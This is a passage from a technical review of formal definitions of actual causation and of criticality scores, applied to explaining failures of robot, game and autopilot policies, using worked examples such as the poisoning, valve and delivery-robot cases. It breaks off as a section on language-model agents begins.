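*From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) applies the 2015 definition to the components inside a robot's policy. In a simulated example, a robot drives at 1 meter per second toward a person 2 meters away, and the run fails if the robot comes within 0.3 meters of the person. One component detects the person and should make the robot brake, but a faulty suppressor blocks the signal, and the robot gets too close after 1.7 seconds. Switching off the suppressor alone does not prevent the failure, because a third component accelerates the robot whenever it falls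 below its target speed. The robot slows to half a meter per second and still gets too close after 3.3 seconds. It stops in time only if the third component also stays idle, as it did in the actual run. The suppressor is therefore an actual cause of the failure, with a responsibility of 1/2.

Ko counts a component as one variable even if the witness changes it at every time step. Counting each step separately would make its responsibility much smaller, so degrees of responsibility are comparable only between analyses that divide a run into variables the same way.

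The witness in this example is also unrealistic, since the policy would never leave the drive idle in a robot that had slowed down. Ko trusts a verdict less the further its witness is from what the policy could produce. The bottle example has the same weakness. Under the 2015 definition, Suzy's throw is a cause only because of a scenario in which she doesn't throw and Billy, whose aim is perfect, misses. Chockler and Halpern use this scenario to illustrate a contingency that an analyst might want to forbid. The 2001 definition can avoid it by using a scenario in which Billy doesn't throw, but the 2015 definition doesn't allow that, because Billy actually threw.

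### When agents respond to earlier actions

In a sequence of decisions, changing one action often changes what agents do later. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that existing definitions don't handle this properly. They consider only actions as possible causes and contingencies. In the case with the pothole and the tree, they would not count lane B as a cause, because avoiding the tree is not an action that an analyst could hold fixed.

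In their first example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. The first poisoning fails the but-for test, because without it the assassin would have used the second chance. The smallest set that passes contains both the first poisoning and the later decision not to poison. It seems wrong to count this restraint as part of the cause of death. Halpern's definition avoids this by holding the restraint fixed as a contingency, so only the first poisoning counts as the cause.

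In their second example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or the victim's wine. An assassin sees which one and poisons the other. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The assassin's action is a but-for cause, since poison in the water would have done no harm. Halpern's definition also counts the bodyguard's choice of the water as a cause, because if the poison is held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. Triantafyllou and colleagues reject this second cause because the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, as the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink lacked the antidote.

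From these cases they derive two properties that a definition should have:

- **Counterfactual eligibility.** An action can be part of a cause only if the agent has the same information at that point in the witness scenario as in the actual run.
- **Actual cause-witness minimality.** No smaller combination of cause and contingency is enough to change the outcome.

The but-for test violates eligibility in the poisoning case, because the assassin finds clean water at the second chance in the witness scenario but poisoned water in the actual run. Halpern's definition violates minimality in the bodyguard case, because the assassin's action, which serves as the contingency, is alone enough to change the outcome. It can also violate eligibility.

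Their own definition builds in both properties. A set of actions $A$ is an actual cause under a contingency $W$ if:

1. The actions in $A$ and $W$ together form a but-for cause, so the outcome changes when they take some alternative values, and no smaller set would do.
2. For every action in $A$, the agent's information is the same in the witness scenario as in the actual run.
3. For every action in $W$, the agent's information is different.

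Here, an agent's information means its information state, the summary of past observations and actions that its policy uses to choose each action. Unlike Halpern's 2015 version, this definition allows contingencies that did not occur. Triantafyllou and colleagues reason that we can infer little from an agent's actual actions about what it should do in a scenario where it has different information.

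The table compares the three definitions. In the last case, which comes from earlier work, the assassin poisons the victim's coffee only because the bodyguard has already put an antidote in it, and the victim survives.

| Case | But-for test | Halpern, 2015 | Triantafyllou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chances to poison | First poisoning and later restraint, together | First poisoning | First poisoning |
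| Antidote in one of two drinks | Assassin's action | Assassin's action; separately, bodyguard's action | Assassin's action |
| Poison only if there is an antidote | Antidote and poison, together | Antidote | Antidote |

The new definition still counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival in the last case, which seems odd because the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee without the antidote. The victim dies only if the antidote is missing and the assassin poisons the coffee anyway. The antidote meets all the conditions for a cause because the bodyguard acts first, on unchanged information, and the assassin responds to new information.

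Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the calculation of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives a responsibility of 1 to an assassin who would have tried only once, but only 1/2 to one who would have used the second chance, because the contingency contains one more action. The formula therefore assigns less responsibility to the more determined killer. The new method does not count an agent's own actions in the contingency, which gives 1 in both cases. It can also average over all of an agent's causes and witnesses, whereas the original formula uses only the cause and witness that give the highest degree.

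### How often the definitions disagree

Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how much these differences matter in a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Four players each hold cards numbered from 1 to $N$. In every round, each player plays one card, and the team with the higher total wins the value of a prize card. The researchers treated one team as the agents and looked for the causes of its losses and draws. They analyzed 50 of these games for each value of $N$ from 4 to 8, using the Gumbel-max model for chance events and assuming that the context and policies were known.

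The outcome of even a simple game can have many causes. In one five-round game, every agent always played the card that matched the prize, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. Under the new definition, this draw has 19 combinations of a cause and a witness. One agent could have won the game for its team by playing a 1 or a 2 in the first round, giving up the largest prize to save a strong card for later.

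With $N = 6$, the two agents take 12 actions per game. According to the eligibility property, in at least half of the games the but-for test wrongly included three or more actions in a cause, and Halpern's definition wrongly included two or more. Halpern's definition typically produced 13 or more causes per game, and in most games at least four of them violated minimality. The but-for test cannot violate minimality because it has no contingencies.

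The researchers then corrected the lists of causes and recalculated each agent's responsibility. The largest total change in the two agents' degrees in any one game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method for assigning responsibility. The total would be 200% if both degrees went from 0 to 1. These maximums show how unfair an uncorrected result could be, not how unfair it usually is. Chockler and Halpern's formula was the most sensitive to breaches of eligibility, but correcting for minimality changed its result in only one of the 250 games.

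The high rate of eligibility breaches is partly due to the game. An agent's information includes the cards left in its hand, so playing a different card in one round nearly always changes its information in the next. Two actions by the same agent can therefore rarely belong to the same cause. The breach rate depends on how much an agent remembers, and would be higher if it remembered every earlier move. An analyst who uses the new definition therefore has to know what information the policy uses, which can be hard to determine for a neural network.

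### The case for Halpern's definition

The experiment shows that the definitions often disagree, but it cannot show which one is right, because the two properties rest on intuitions about a few stories. Someone who prefers Halpern's definition can accept its result for the bodyguard, since the poison was in the wine and an antidote there would have neutralized it. Being a cause is also different from being in control or at fault. Halpern's definition already distinguishes the assassin from the bodyguard, giving the assassin a responsibility of 1 and the bodyguard 1/2, and Chockler and Halpern state that their measures deliberately leave out intentions.

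Another defense is to consider how normal a scenario is. Halpern argued in 2008 that structural equations alone cannot determine what caused what, and added a ranking of situations from more to less normal. A witness then counts only if its scenario is normal enough. This solves the case of the poisoned coffee, since an assassin who poisons only coffee that contains an antidote would not normally poison coffee without one. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, notes that Halpern and others have since questioned whether the cases that motivated this addition are genuine counterexamples.

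Triantafyllou and colleagues reply that considering normality doesn't resolve the water and wine example. The assassin always avoids the antidote, so any scenario with the poison and the antidote in the same drink is abnormal. Excluding these scenarios removes both the bodyguard and the assassin as causes, which leaves the death with no cause.

A finer ranking can answer this objection. The witness against the assassin needs only one departure from what the agents would have done, poisoning the water despite the antidote. The witness against the bodyguard needs two, because the antidote moves to the wine and the assassin poisons the wine anyway. If causes rank higher when their witnesses are more normal, as in Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock's graded version of the theory, the assassin ranks first. But counting departures requires knowing how each agent would respond to new information,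 and the new definition uses the same knowledge.

The better definition probably depends on the purpose. For judging the bodyguard, it seems right to ask whether any choice open to them would have saved the victim, and the new definition reflects this. Halpern's extra cause is useful for preventing another death, because it shows that the antidote would have worked in the other drink if the assassin had not seen where it went. This suggests hiding the bodyguard's choice.

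### Adding chance

Halpern and Pearl designed their definition for deterministic systems. When outcomes depend on chance, one can apply it by putting all the randomness into the context, but the context is often unknown. Fenton-Glynn extends the definition to probabilistic models.

The probability-raising test used for precursors would not work here, because it also fails in cases of preemption. In Fenton-Glynn's example, the crime boss Corleone orders Sonny to kill a police chief, and a rival, Barzini, gives the same order to Turk. Sonny arrives first and kills the chief, so Turk never shoots. If Sonny had missed, guards would have taken the chief to safety before Turk arrived. Suppose Sonny hits his target half the time and Turk nine times in ten. Corleone's order lowered the probability of death from 0.9 to 0.5 but still caused the death.

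Fenton-Glynn's solution is to compare probabilities under a contingency. Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Pouring*, state the condition as follows. Choose a causal path from $X$ to the outcome $Y$, and let $W$ be the variables off the path and $Z$ those along it. $X = x$ rather than $x'$ is an actual cause of $Y$ if, for every subset $Z'$ of $Z$,

$$P\big(Y \mid do(W = w^*,\ X = x,\ Z' = z^*)\big) > P\big(Y \mid do(W = w^*,\ X = x')\big)$$

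The starred values are the actual ones, and $do$ means that the analyst sets the variables to these values instead of observing them. If we hold fixed the fact that Turk did not shoot, the probability of death is at least 0.5 with Corleone's order and 0 without it, so his order is a cause. Barzini's order is not a cause, because it makes no difference while Sonny shoots.

Suppose the model of the robot contains only the lane and the outcome. Lane B fails more often than lane A, so taking lane B counts as an actual cause of every failure there, even when a fallen tree blocked both lanes. Adding the tree to the model as a variable off the path corrects this, because once the tree has fallen the probability of failure is 1 in either lane. The extension removes the need to infer the context, but it can distinguish one run from another only by the variables in the model.

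Maldonado and colleagues use the inequality to choose a better action after a simulated robot spills what it is pouring. They look for other values of a variable, such as the width of the target container, for which the right-hand side is lower than the left. They then select the value closest to the original among those with a predicted probability of spilling below a threshold such as 0.1.

### Computing actual causes

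In an exact search, each action can belong to the cause, the contingency or neither, so twelve actions give $3^{12}$, or 531,441, combinations, before considering which alternative actions to try. Ko notes that deciding whether something is an actual cause under the 2015 definition is D<sup>P</sup>-complete. A problem in this class combines a problem in NP, here finding a witness, with one whose complement is in NP, here confirming that no smaller set would do. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) describes the problem as NP-complete, which fits single-variable causes, whose minimality needs no check. The paper proposes polynomial-time approximate algorithms with adjustable precision.

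Triantafyllou and Radanovic adapted Monte Carlo tree search to focus a limited number of simulations on the most promising combinations. Their method skips branches that the minimality condition or the responsibility formula makes irrelevant. In the card games Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, it nearly always estimated responsibility better than random or exhaustive search with the same number of simulations.

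In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) replace the search for one witness with an average over randomly drawn contingencies. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. A finite sample can still miss a witness if very few contingencies reveal the dependence, and in the worst case finding it by sampling takes as much computation as checking every combination.

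Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, turn a version of Fenton-Glynn's definition into logical and arithmetic constraints. An SMT solver, a general-purpose program, then looks for a cause that satisfies them. To save time, they first group similar states and split a group only if the solver finds no cause. They tested the method on a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill (Mountain Car), the landing game Lunar Lander and a simulated F-16 autopilot. The table shows results for the largest model of each task, using the faster of two rules for splitting groups. All tests ran on a single processor core.

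| Task | States | Without grouping | With grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 27,547 | 18 s | 1.2 s |
| Lunar Lander | 47,915 | 39 s | 9.9 s |
| F-16, reaching a set speed | 13,842 | 9,582 s | 396 s |
| F-16, reaching a set altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 s | 320 s |

The F-16 models took much longer despite having fewer states. Their runs are longer and branch less, which makes the search harder. For some of the smallest models, grouping took slightly more time than it saved.

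In one F-16 run, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to 1,400 feet. The solver identified a state at 1,293 feet from which failure was certain. The aircraft had climbed so quickly that the autopilot made an abrupt correction, which exceeded the G-force limit. In a similar state at 1,241 feet, the probability of failure was only 0.19.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues added noise with randomly generated probabilities to the originally deterministic environments. The experiments show how fast the method runs, but the causes it found may therefore not apply to a real aircraft or even to the original simulators.

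Their comparison of probabilities also differs from Fenton-Glynn's in a way that can mislead. In a small Mountain Car example, half of the runs enter a certain state. The probability of entering it and then failing is 0.345, and the probability of failing without entering it is 0.15, so the state counts as a cause. This works because runs are equally likely to enter the state or not. If instead 90% of runs entered the state and one in five of those failed, while the other 10% all failed, the two probabilities would be 0.18 and 0.10. The state would still count as a cause, even though runs that entered it failed much less often.

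Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, study computer-controlled machines without needing a model of their internal workings. They simulated a neural network steering a car along a track with obstacles, and collected 32 crashes. For each crash, they looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce it with all the others removed. Only obstacles the car had observed could be part of the explanation. The car also had to hit the same obstacle as before, because removing one obstacle might otherwise cause a different crash further along the track, and they would then be explaining the wrong event.

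An exhaustive search simulates the drive with every subset of the observed obstacles. The faster method first removes obstacles at random to estimate each one's responsibility. It then adds them back in order of responsibility until the crash recurs, and can then check whether a smaller subset of the added obstacles would also cause the crash. The table gives the median number of simulated drives per crash.

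| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search | Guided search with final check, 200 random trials | Guided search without final check, 100 random trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 105 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 105 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 109 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 109 |

With the final check, the guided search typically found explanations of 2 or 3 obstacles, as small as those from the exhaustive search, compared with 5 to 10 obstacles without the check. Estimating responsibility reduces the number of drives mainly on the more crowded tracks. With 6 obstacles, the exhaustive search needed the fewest drives. With 9 obstacles, the guided search with the final check needed slightly fewer drives than the exhaustive search (177 against 192), but only when it used 100 random trials.

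These explanations identify obstacles that were enough to produce the crash, whereas Halpern's definition requires that changing the cause would have prevented the crash under some contingency. Elimelech and colleagues plan to look for sets of obstacles whose removal would prevent the crash, which they suggest may explain failures better. Their causal model also treats the whole drive as a single step from obstacles to outcome, so it can show that the third obstacle mattered but not which turn of the steering wheel made the crash unavoidable.

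## Where criticality scores and actual causation disagree

A list of the most critical decisions in a failed run can be very different from a list of the decisions that formal definitions of actual causation count as causes, although the two match exactly in the simplest kind of run.

### When they agree

Suppose the environment and the policy are both deterministic, and a run has a return of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. For any action in a failed run, best minus worst under the agent's own policy is 1 if the action was a but-for cause of the failure, and 0 if it was not. The proof has four steps:

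1. Each action available in state $s_t$ leads to exactly one continuation, so $Q_\pi(s_t,a)$ is the outcome the run would have had with action $a$. It is either 0 or 1.
2. The run failed, so the action taken has a value of 0, the lowest possible.
3. If that action was a but-for cause, some alternative would have led to success. The alternative has a value of 1, so the gap is 1.
4. Conversely, if the gap is 1, some action has a value of 1. It cannot be the action taken, so it is an alternative that would have prevented the failure.

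The state must include everything that affects the rest of the run, such as the time left and any memory the policy uses. The values must also come from the agent's own policy. If they come from the best policy instead, an action can have a value of 1 even though the run failed, because the agent could still have recovered later.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* proves that a single but-for cause is an actual cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Such a cause also meets the conditions set by Triantafyllou and colleagues, since changing one action does not alter what the agent knew when it chose. In this setting, a gap of 1 therefore identifies an actual cause under all of these definitions. A gap of 0 rules out only a but-for cause, so the action may still be an actual cause in cases of preemption.

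Other scores also respond to but-for causes here, but by different amounts. If $k$ of the $m$ available actions would have saved the run, with $k \ge 1$, then best minus average is $1 - k/m$, the variance is $(k/m)(1-k/m)$, and true criticality for one random step is $-k/m$. With ten actions, these come to 0.9, 0.09 and −0.1 if one action would have saved the run, and 0.1, 0.09 and −0.9 if nine would have. True criticality is never positive in such a run, because a random action cannot do worse than fail, so an analyst who looks only for high values of it will miss every but-for cause.

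Dawid and Senn (2023) describe the same situation in medicine in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. If doctors knew enough about a patient to predict the response to each treatment perfectly, the average effect for patients like that one would equal the effect on the individual. Dawid and Senn consider such cases very unusual in medicine, but they are routine in a deterministic simulator.

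### What averaging hides

When chance affects the outcome, an action value is an average over contexts, the possible settings of all the noise. Let $F_a$ be the event that action $a$ leads to failure, and $F_b$ the same for action $b$. The failures of $a$ include contexts where $b$ would also fail and contexts where only $a$ fails. The failures of $b$ divide in the same way. Subtracting one total from the other cancels the shared failures:

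$$P(F_a) - P(F_b) = P(\text{only } a \text{ fails}) - P(\text{only } b \text{ fails})$$

The left side is the difference between the two action values. The choice decides the outcome in every context counted on the right side, but the two groups of contexts are counted with opposite signs, so they can cancel out.

When an agent guesses the result of a fair coin toss, heads and tails each win half the time, so both guesses have a value of 0.5. The difference between the best and worst action values, the variance of those values and the true criticality are all 0. Yet in every run, the other guess would have produced the opposite result, so the guess is always a but-for cause of the outcome.

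Now suppose the agent presses one of two buttons that are connected to nothing, and the coin alone decides whether it wins. The action values are the same as before, but the choice never makes a difference. Rollouts that record only the action and the result cannot distinguish this game from the guessing game. Dawid and Senn give the range that such data allow. If the two actions succeed with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the share $\xi$ of contexts in which the choice decides the outcome satisfies

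$$|p-q| \le \xi \le 1 - |p+q-1|$$

For the coin, this range runs from 0 to 1. The gap is therefore only a lower limit on how often a choice matters.

Criticality scores and actual causation agree again when the context is fixed. If the coin has landed on heads, guessing heads has a value of 1 and guessing tails a value of 0. Adding the hidden coin to the state therefore raises the gap between the two values from 0 to 1, although the game has not changed. Whether to add it depends on the purpose of the score. An agent that cannot see the coin has no reason to prefer either guess, so a gap of 0 correctly describes its decision.

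*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proves a more general version of the identity, in which the difference in expected utility between an action and a default equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. The paper's example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Four out of five patients survive with either treatment, so the gap between them is zero.

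The deaths have different causes, however. The first treatment kills no one, so its benefit is 0.30 and its harm is 0. The second saves 40% of all patients from death but kills another 10% who would have lived without it. Half of the deaths after the second treatment would therefore not have happened without it.

### The junction and the road

The delivery robot's two choices show that a criticality score can rank decisions in the opposite order from their probability of having caused the failure. The best-minus-worst score is 40 times as high at the junction as on the road. But if the hazards on each route are independent, the probability of being a but-for cause of the failure is 0.10 for going Left at the junction and 0.92 for taking lane B on the road. The table breaks down all runs, including successful ones, under the same assumption.

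| Choice | Only the robot's action fails | Only the alternative fails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left instead of Right | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.80 |
| Lane B instead of lane A | 0.092 | 0.072 | +0.02 |

The junction's high score comes from the 81% of runs in which going Left saved the parcel, and none of those runs failed. In a failed run, the choice can be a but-for cause only in the contexts in the first column. Dividing the shares of those contexts by the overall failure rate of 0.10 gives the probabilities of 0.10 and 0.92.

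Under the Gumbel-max model, if the same noise decides the cliff path and lane B, the probabilities fall to 0 for the junction and 0.20 for the lane, so the lane is still the more likely cause. This order may not hold in every model. If the cliff path were passable on exactly the days when lane B fails, going Left would be a but-for cause of every failure.

For successful runs, the score and the causal test rank decisions in the same order. If hazards are independent, a successful delivery would have failed with probability 0.90 if the robot had gone Right, but only 0.08 if it had taken lane A. Criticality scores are therefore more useful for explaining why a good policy succeeds than why it sometimes fails.

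The disagreement comes partly from which actions are compared. The best-minus-worst score includes alternatives that are worse than what the agent did, but an action can be a cause of failure only if some alternative would have worked. Measuring how far the agent's action falls short of the best available action avoids this problem. This shortfall is 0 at the junction and 0.02 on the road, so it ranks the two states in the same order as the but-for probabilities in both models.

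Dividing the shortfall by the failure rate also gives Tian and Pearl's lower bound on the probability that the choice was a but-for cause.

### Two valves

Criticality scores and actual causation can also disagree when nothing is random. Suppose a maintenance robot passes two valves, one after the other, and cannot go back. The room floods if it leaves either valve open, and its fixed policy leaves both open.

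Under that policy, closing the first valve would not help, because the robot would still leave the second one open. Closing the second would not help either, because the first is already open. Both gaps are therefore 0, and neither act alone is a but-for cause. Under the best policy, the gap at the first valve is 1, because a robot that closed it would then close the second. The gap at the second valve is still 0, because by then the flood is unavoidable.

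Elimelech and colleagues describe a similar case in which several arsonists drop matches and any one match is enough to start the fire. Each arsonist is an actual cause of the fire but not a but-for cause. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the two open valves together are the cause, so leaving either one open is part of a cause and has a responsibility of 1/2. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under this definition.

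The best-policy gaps depend on the order of the valves, while Halpern's definition treats both valves the same. The definition of Triantafyllou and colleagues can produce either pattern, depending on what the robot remembers. If it remembers closing the first valve, its information at the second valve differs between the actual run and the alternative. The second choice is then a contingency and only the first is a cause, which matches the best-policy gaps of 1 and 0. If the robot sees only the valve in front of it and remembers nothing, its information is the same in both runs, and both choices are part of the cause.

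An analyst who replays one choice at a time will never find this fault, however many rollouts they run. Taking random actions at both valves would reveal it, because the robot would close both a quarter of the time. True criticality at the first valve is 0 for one random step and −0.25 for two.

The fault-localization method of Pouget and colleagues can also find it, because the method changes several actions in the same run. If it closed each valve half the time and treated states at the second valve as the same regardless of the first valve's condition, both valves would get a Tarantula score of 0.25, well below the neutral 0.5. McNamee and Chockler similarly suggest that causal rankings could look for combinations of actions in different states that affect the reward together.

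### Later choices that respond

The example of the assassin who would have poisoned the water at a second chance has the same gaps as the valve example. If the victim's survival counts as success, both gaps are 0 under the assassin's own policy. Under the policy that is best for the victim, the gap is 1 at the first chance and 0 at the second. But Halpern's definition counts only the poisoning at the first chance as a cause, not the assassin's later restraint. Even together, the two sets of gaps therefore cannot determine which choices caused the outcome.

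The cases differ in how the analyst treats the later choice. An action value lets the policy respond, while Halpern's definition allows the analyst to hold the assassin's restraint fixed. Holding the second choice fixed does not help in the valve case, because the robot left that valve open in the actual run.

An analyst with a simulator can run both versions of the test by changing one action and then either letting the policy choose the later actions or repeating the recorded ones. Removing the poisoning changes the outcome only when the recorded actions are repeated. If both replays end in failure, as they do for each valve, the analyst has to try changing more than one action. A run with 200 steps and two possible actions at each step has 200 possible single changes but 19,900 possible pairs of changes.

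Repeating recorded actions can produce unrealistic scenarios. For example, a robot that has changed lanes might repeat steering movements meant for its old lane and hit a wall. Halpern's verdict on the bodyguard depends on a similarly unrealistic scenario. The gap of 0 for the bodyguard's choice instead matches the verdict of Triantafyllou and colleagues.

### Causes that are not errors

The best available action can cause a failure without being an error, as going Left sometimes does. Chockler and Halpern make a similar point about a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor may have a responsibility of 1 for the death, but perhaps deserves no blame if the doctor did not know about the side effect. They add that what the doctor should have known may matter more in legal arguments than what the doctor knew.

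But-for causes are easier to find when there are many alternatives. An agent guessing a random four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance whichever code it picks, so the gap is 0. Yet every wrong guess is a but-for cause of failure, because the agent could have picked the right code. Telling the agent that its guess caused the failure would not help it guess better next time.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a measure of blame that is much closer to a criticality score. For an outcome $\varphi$, they compare the action taken with an alternative $a'$:

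$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\big(0,\ P(\varphi \mid a) - P(\varphi \mid a')\big)$$

The probabilities are those the agent assigned before acting. If all actions have the same cost, the degree of blameworthiness is the largest value of $\delta$ over the alternatives. When $\varphi$ is failure and the agent's beliefs are accurate, this degree equals the shortfall from the best action. The robot's blameworthiness is therefore 0.02 for taking lane B and 0 for going Left, guessing the coin or guessing the code.

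The blameworthiness of choosing lane B is 0.02 however the two lanes' hazards are linked. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame for the same choice ranges from 0.02 to 0.10, because it counts the runs in which only lane B fails without subtracting those in which only lane A fails. Halpern, who co-created the Halpern-Pearl definition, helped develop both measures, which differ in the same way as causal tests and action gaps.

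Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also reduce blameworthiness when the better action would have required a sacrifice. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, the largest possible difference, but people would not usually blame him for the death.

The outcome also has to be specific. In another of their examples, six people are about to die, and pulling a lever would give one of them an 80% chance of survival but cannot save the other five. Someone who doesn't pull it has some blame for that one person's death and none for the other five. If an analyst defined success as everyone surviving, the gap would be 0 and the lever would appear not to matter.

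### The cases side by side

The table shows the value of the best action minus the value of the worst for each decision in a run that ended badly. Where chance is involved, it gives two but-for probabilities, the first assuming independent hazards and the second using the Gumbel-max model. The other causal verdicts follow Halpern's 2015 definition of actual causation.

| Decision | Gap, own policy | Gap, best policy | Causal verdict | Main reason for the difference |
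|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fatal step, no chance involved | 1 | 1 | But-for cause | No difference |
| Guessing a coin | 0 | 0 | But-for cause in every run | Score averages over noise |
| Robot goes Left | 0.80 | 0.82 | But-for cause with probability 0.10 or 0 | Score compares with a worse action |
| Robot takes lane B | 0.02 | 0.02 | But-for cause with probability 0.92 or 0.20 | Score averages over noise |
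| First valve left open | 0 | 1 | Part of a cause, responsibility 1/2 | Definition changes the later choice too |
| Second valve left open | 0 | 0 | Part of a cause, responsibility 1/2 | Definition changes the earlier choice too |
| First poisoning | 0 | 1 | Cause, responsibility 1/2 | Definition holds the later choice fixed |
| Bodyguard's choice of drink | 0 | 0 | Cause, responsibility 1/2 | Definition holds the assassin's choice fixed |

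Changing the score can remove some of these differences. Comparing with the best action instead of the worst ranks the robot's two choices correctly, and changing several actions at once reveals the effect of the valves. Removing the effect of averaging is harder because it requires knowing what another action would have done in the same context.

### The case for a more causal score

McNamee and Chockler prefer causal rankings of policy decisions to formulas borrowed from software testing, but their measure is an average effect. It scores the coin guess 0 and the robot's choice of lane −0.01, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement with actual causation.

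*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* distinguishes type causality, which covers general statements such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from actual causality, which concerns particular events, such as why one smoker developed cancer. McNamee and Chockler's ranking falls under type causality.

Richens and colleagues argue that what would have happened to the individual should influence decisions as well as explanations. They point out that doctors prefer the treatment that never kills, although both have the same survival rate. Their proposal subtracts a penalty for expected harm from the expected utility:

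$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[h]$$

Here $h$ is the harm compared with a default action, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent avoids causing it. In a drug-dosing model based on trial data, this approach found doses that were significantly less harmful but no less effective.

For the robot, the result depends on facts that the action values don't contain. Suppose lane B is the default and lane A has a delivery probability 0.02 higher. If the hazards in the two lanes are independent, 7.2% of all parcels would be lost in lane A but delivered in lane B, so a robot with $\lambda$ above 0.28 would stay in the worse lane. If a single random number decides the outcome in both lanes, switching to lane A never causes harm, and the robot should switch whatever the value of $\lambda$.

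### The case for keeping scores as averages

Dawid and Senn call the use of counterfactuals in treatment decisions dangerously misguided. In one of their examples, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. These data are consistent with the treatment harming anywhere from 0% to 21% of all patients, who would have recovered without it. At the upper limit, a decision-maker with $\lambda$ above 1.33 would withhold the treatment, and the recovery rate would fall from 49% to 21%. Dawid and Senn object that any rule that departs from the average effect leads to fewer recoveries. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) similarly concludes that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactuals will generally lead to more deaths.

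Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different problem, which appears when there are more than two possible outcomes. They rank six outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects) and compare three hypothetical options:

| Option | Possible outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Rank 1 for one-sixth of patients, rank 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
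| Strong antibiotics | Rank 2 for half, rank 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Rank 3 for five-sixths, rank 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Always switching to the option that helps more people than it harms therefore leads from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and back to no treatment, a cycle that ranking by expected utility cannot produce.

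The circle cannot arise for the robot because its deliveries either succeed or fail. With only two outcomes, the averaging identity implies that the share of runs helped minus the share harmed equals the difference in success rates, so both methods give the same ranking. The circle could arise in a game with many possible scores if an analyst ranked actions by how often each would have beaten another.

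Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) prove in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that counterfactual preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility if a decision-maker ranks whole sets of possible outcomes, including those that did not occur. Violations of the axioms arise when someone considers only the outcomes that did occur.

Koch and colleagues also reconsider an example in which a counterfactual rule seems absurd. A Russian roulette player can choose a one-in-six or a one-in-seven chance of death. If the two results are independent and the rule gives only half credit for lives saved by the safer option, it recommends the more dangerous option. They then apply the same numbers to a judge choosing between release and cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest for about 14% of people but cause one for about 12%. A judge might reasonably give more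 weight to the people harmed by the state's intervention, so whether the rule is sensible depends on the setting.

This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it does not supply the missing information. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can calculate an expected counterfactual utility from the separate results of each action only if the utility has a special additive form. A utility with an extra penalty for harm lacks this form, which is why the robot's decision changed with the assumed link between the lanes.

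### Choosing what to watch, fix or explain

Grushin and colleagues designed their criticality measure to show the possible impact of bad decisions "even before those decisions are made". At that point there is no failure to explain, and a supervisor needs to know how much reward is at stake on average. A high score at the junction is useful for this purpose, even though going Left is rarely the cause of a failure.

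Grushin and colleagues' measure takes low values where the agent's own policy is bad, and they suggest looking for a definition that avoids this. Such a definition would change the comparison policy, but the score would still be an average.

A developer who wants to improve the policy also needs averages. With separate hazards, taking lane B was a but-for cause of 92% of the robot's failures, but always taking lane A would only reduce the failure rate from 10% to 8%. It would prevent the 9.2% of runs in which only lane B fails and add the 7.2% in which only lane A fails. The share of failures that a choice caused can therefore be much larger than the net reduction in failures from changing it.

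The causal figures are more useful for deciding whether the robot needs better information. A robot that could see which lane was clear would fail only when both were blocked. With separate hazards, its failure rate would be 0.8%, compared with 8% for a robot that always takes lane A. If one random number decides both lanes, a sensor would not help, because lane A is clear whenever lane B is. Similarly, seeing the coin would let an agent win every guessing game but would not help if its buttons did nothing.

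Someone investigating a particular failure has to answer the causal question, even if the answer is only a range. A log of the conditions in both lanes on each trip could narrow that range, and it would also show whether a sensor was worth buying.

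## Finding the decisive step in runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text. It reasons about its task, calls a tool such as a web search or a refund form, reads the result and continues. Its policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. When a run fails, developers want to know which step caused the failure, but most criticality scores are hard to apply to these agents.

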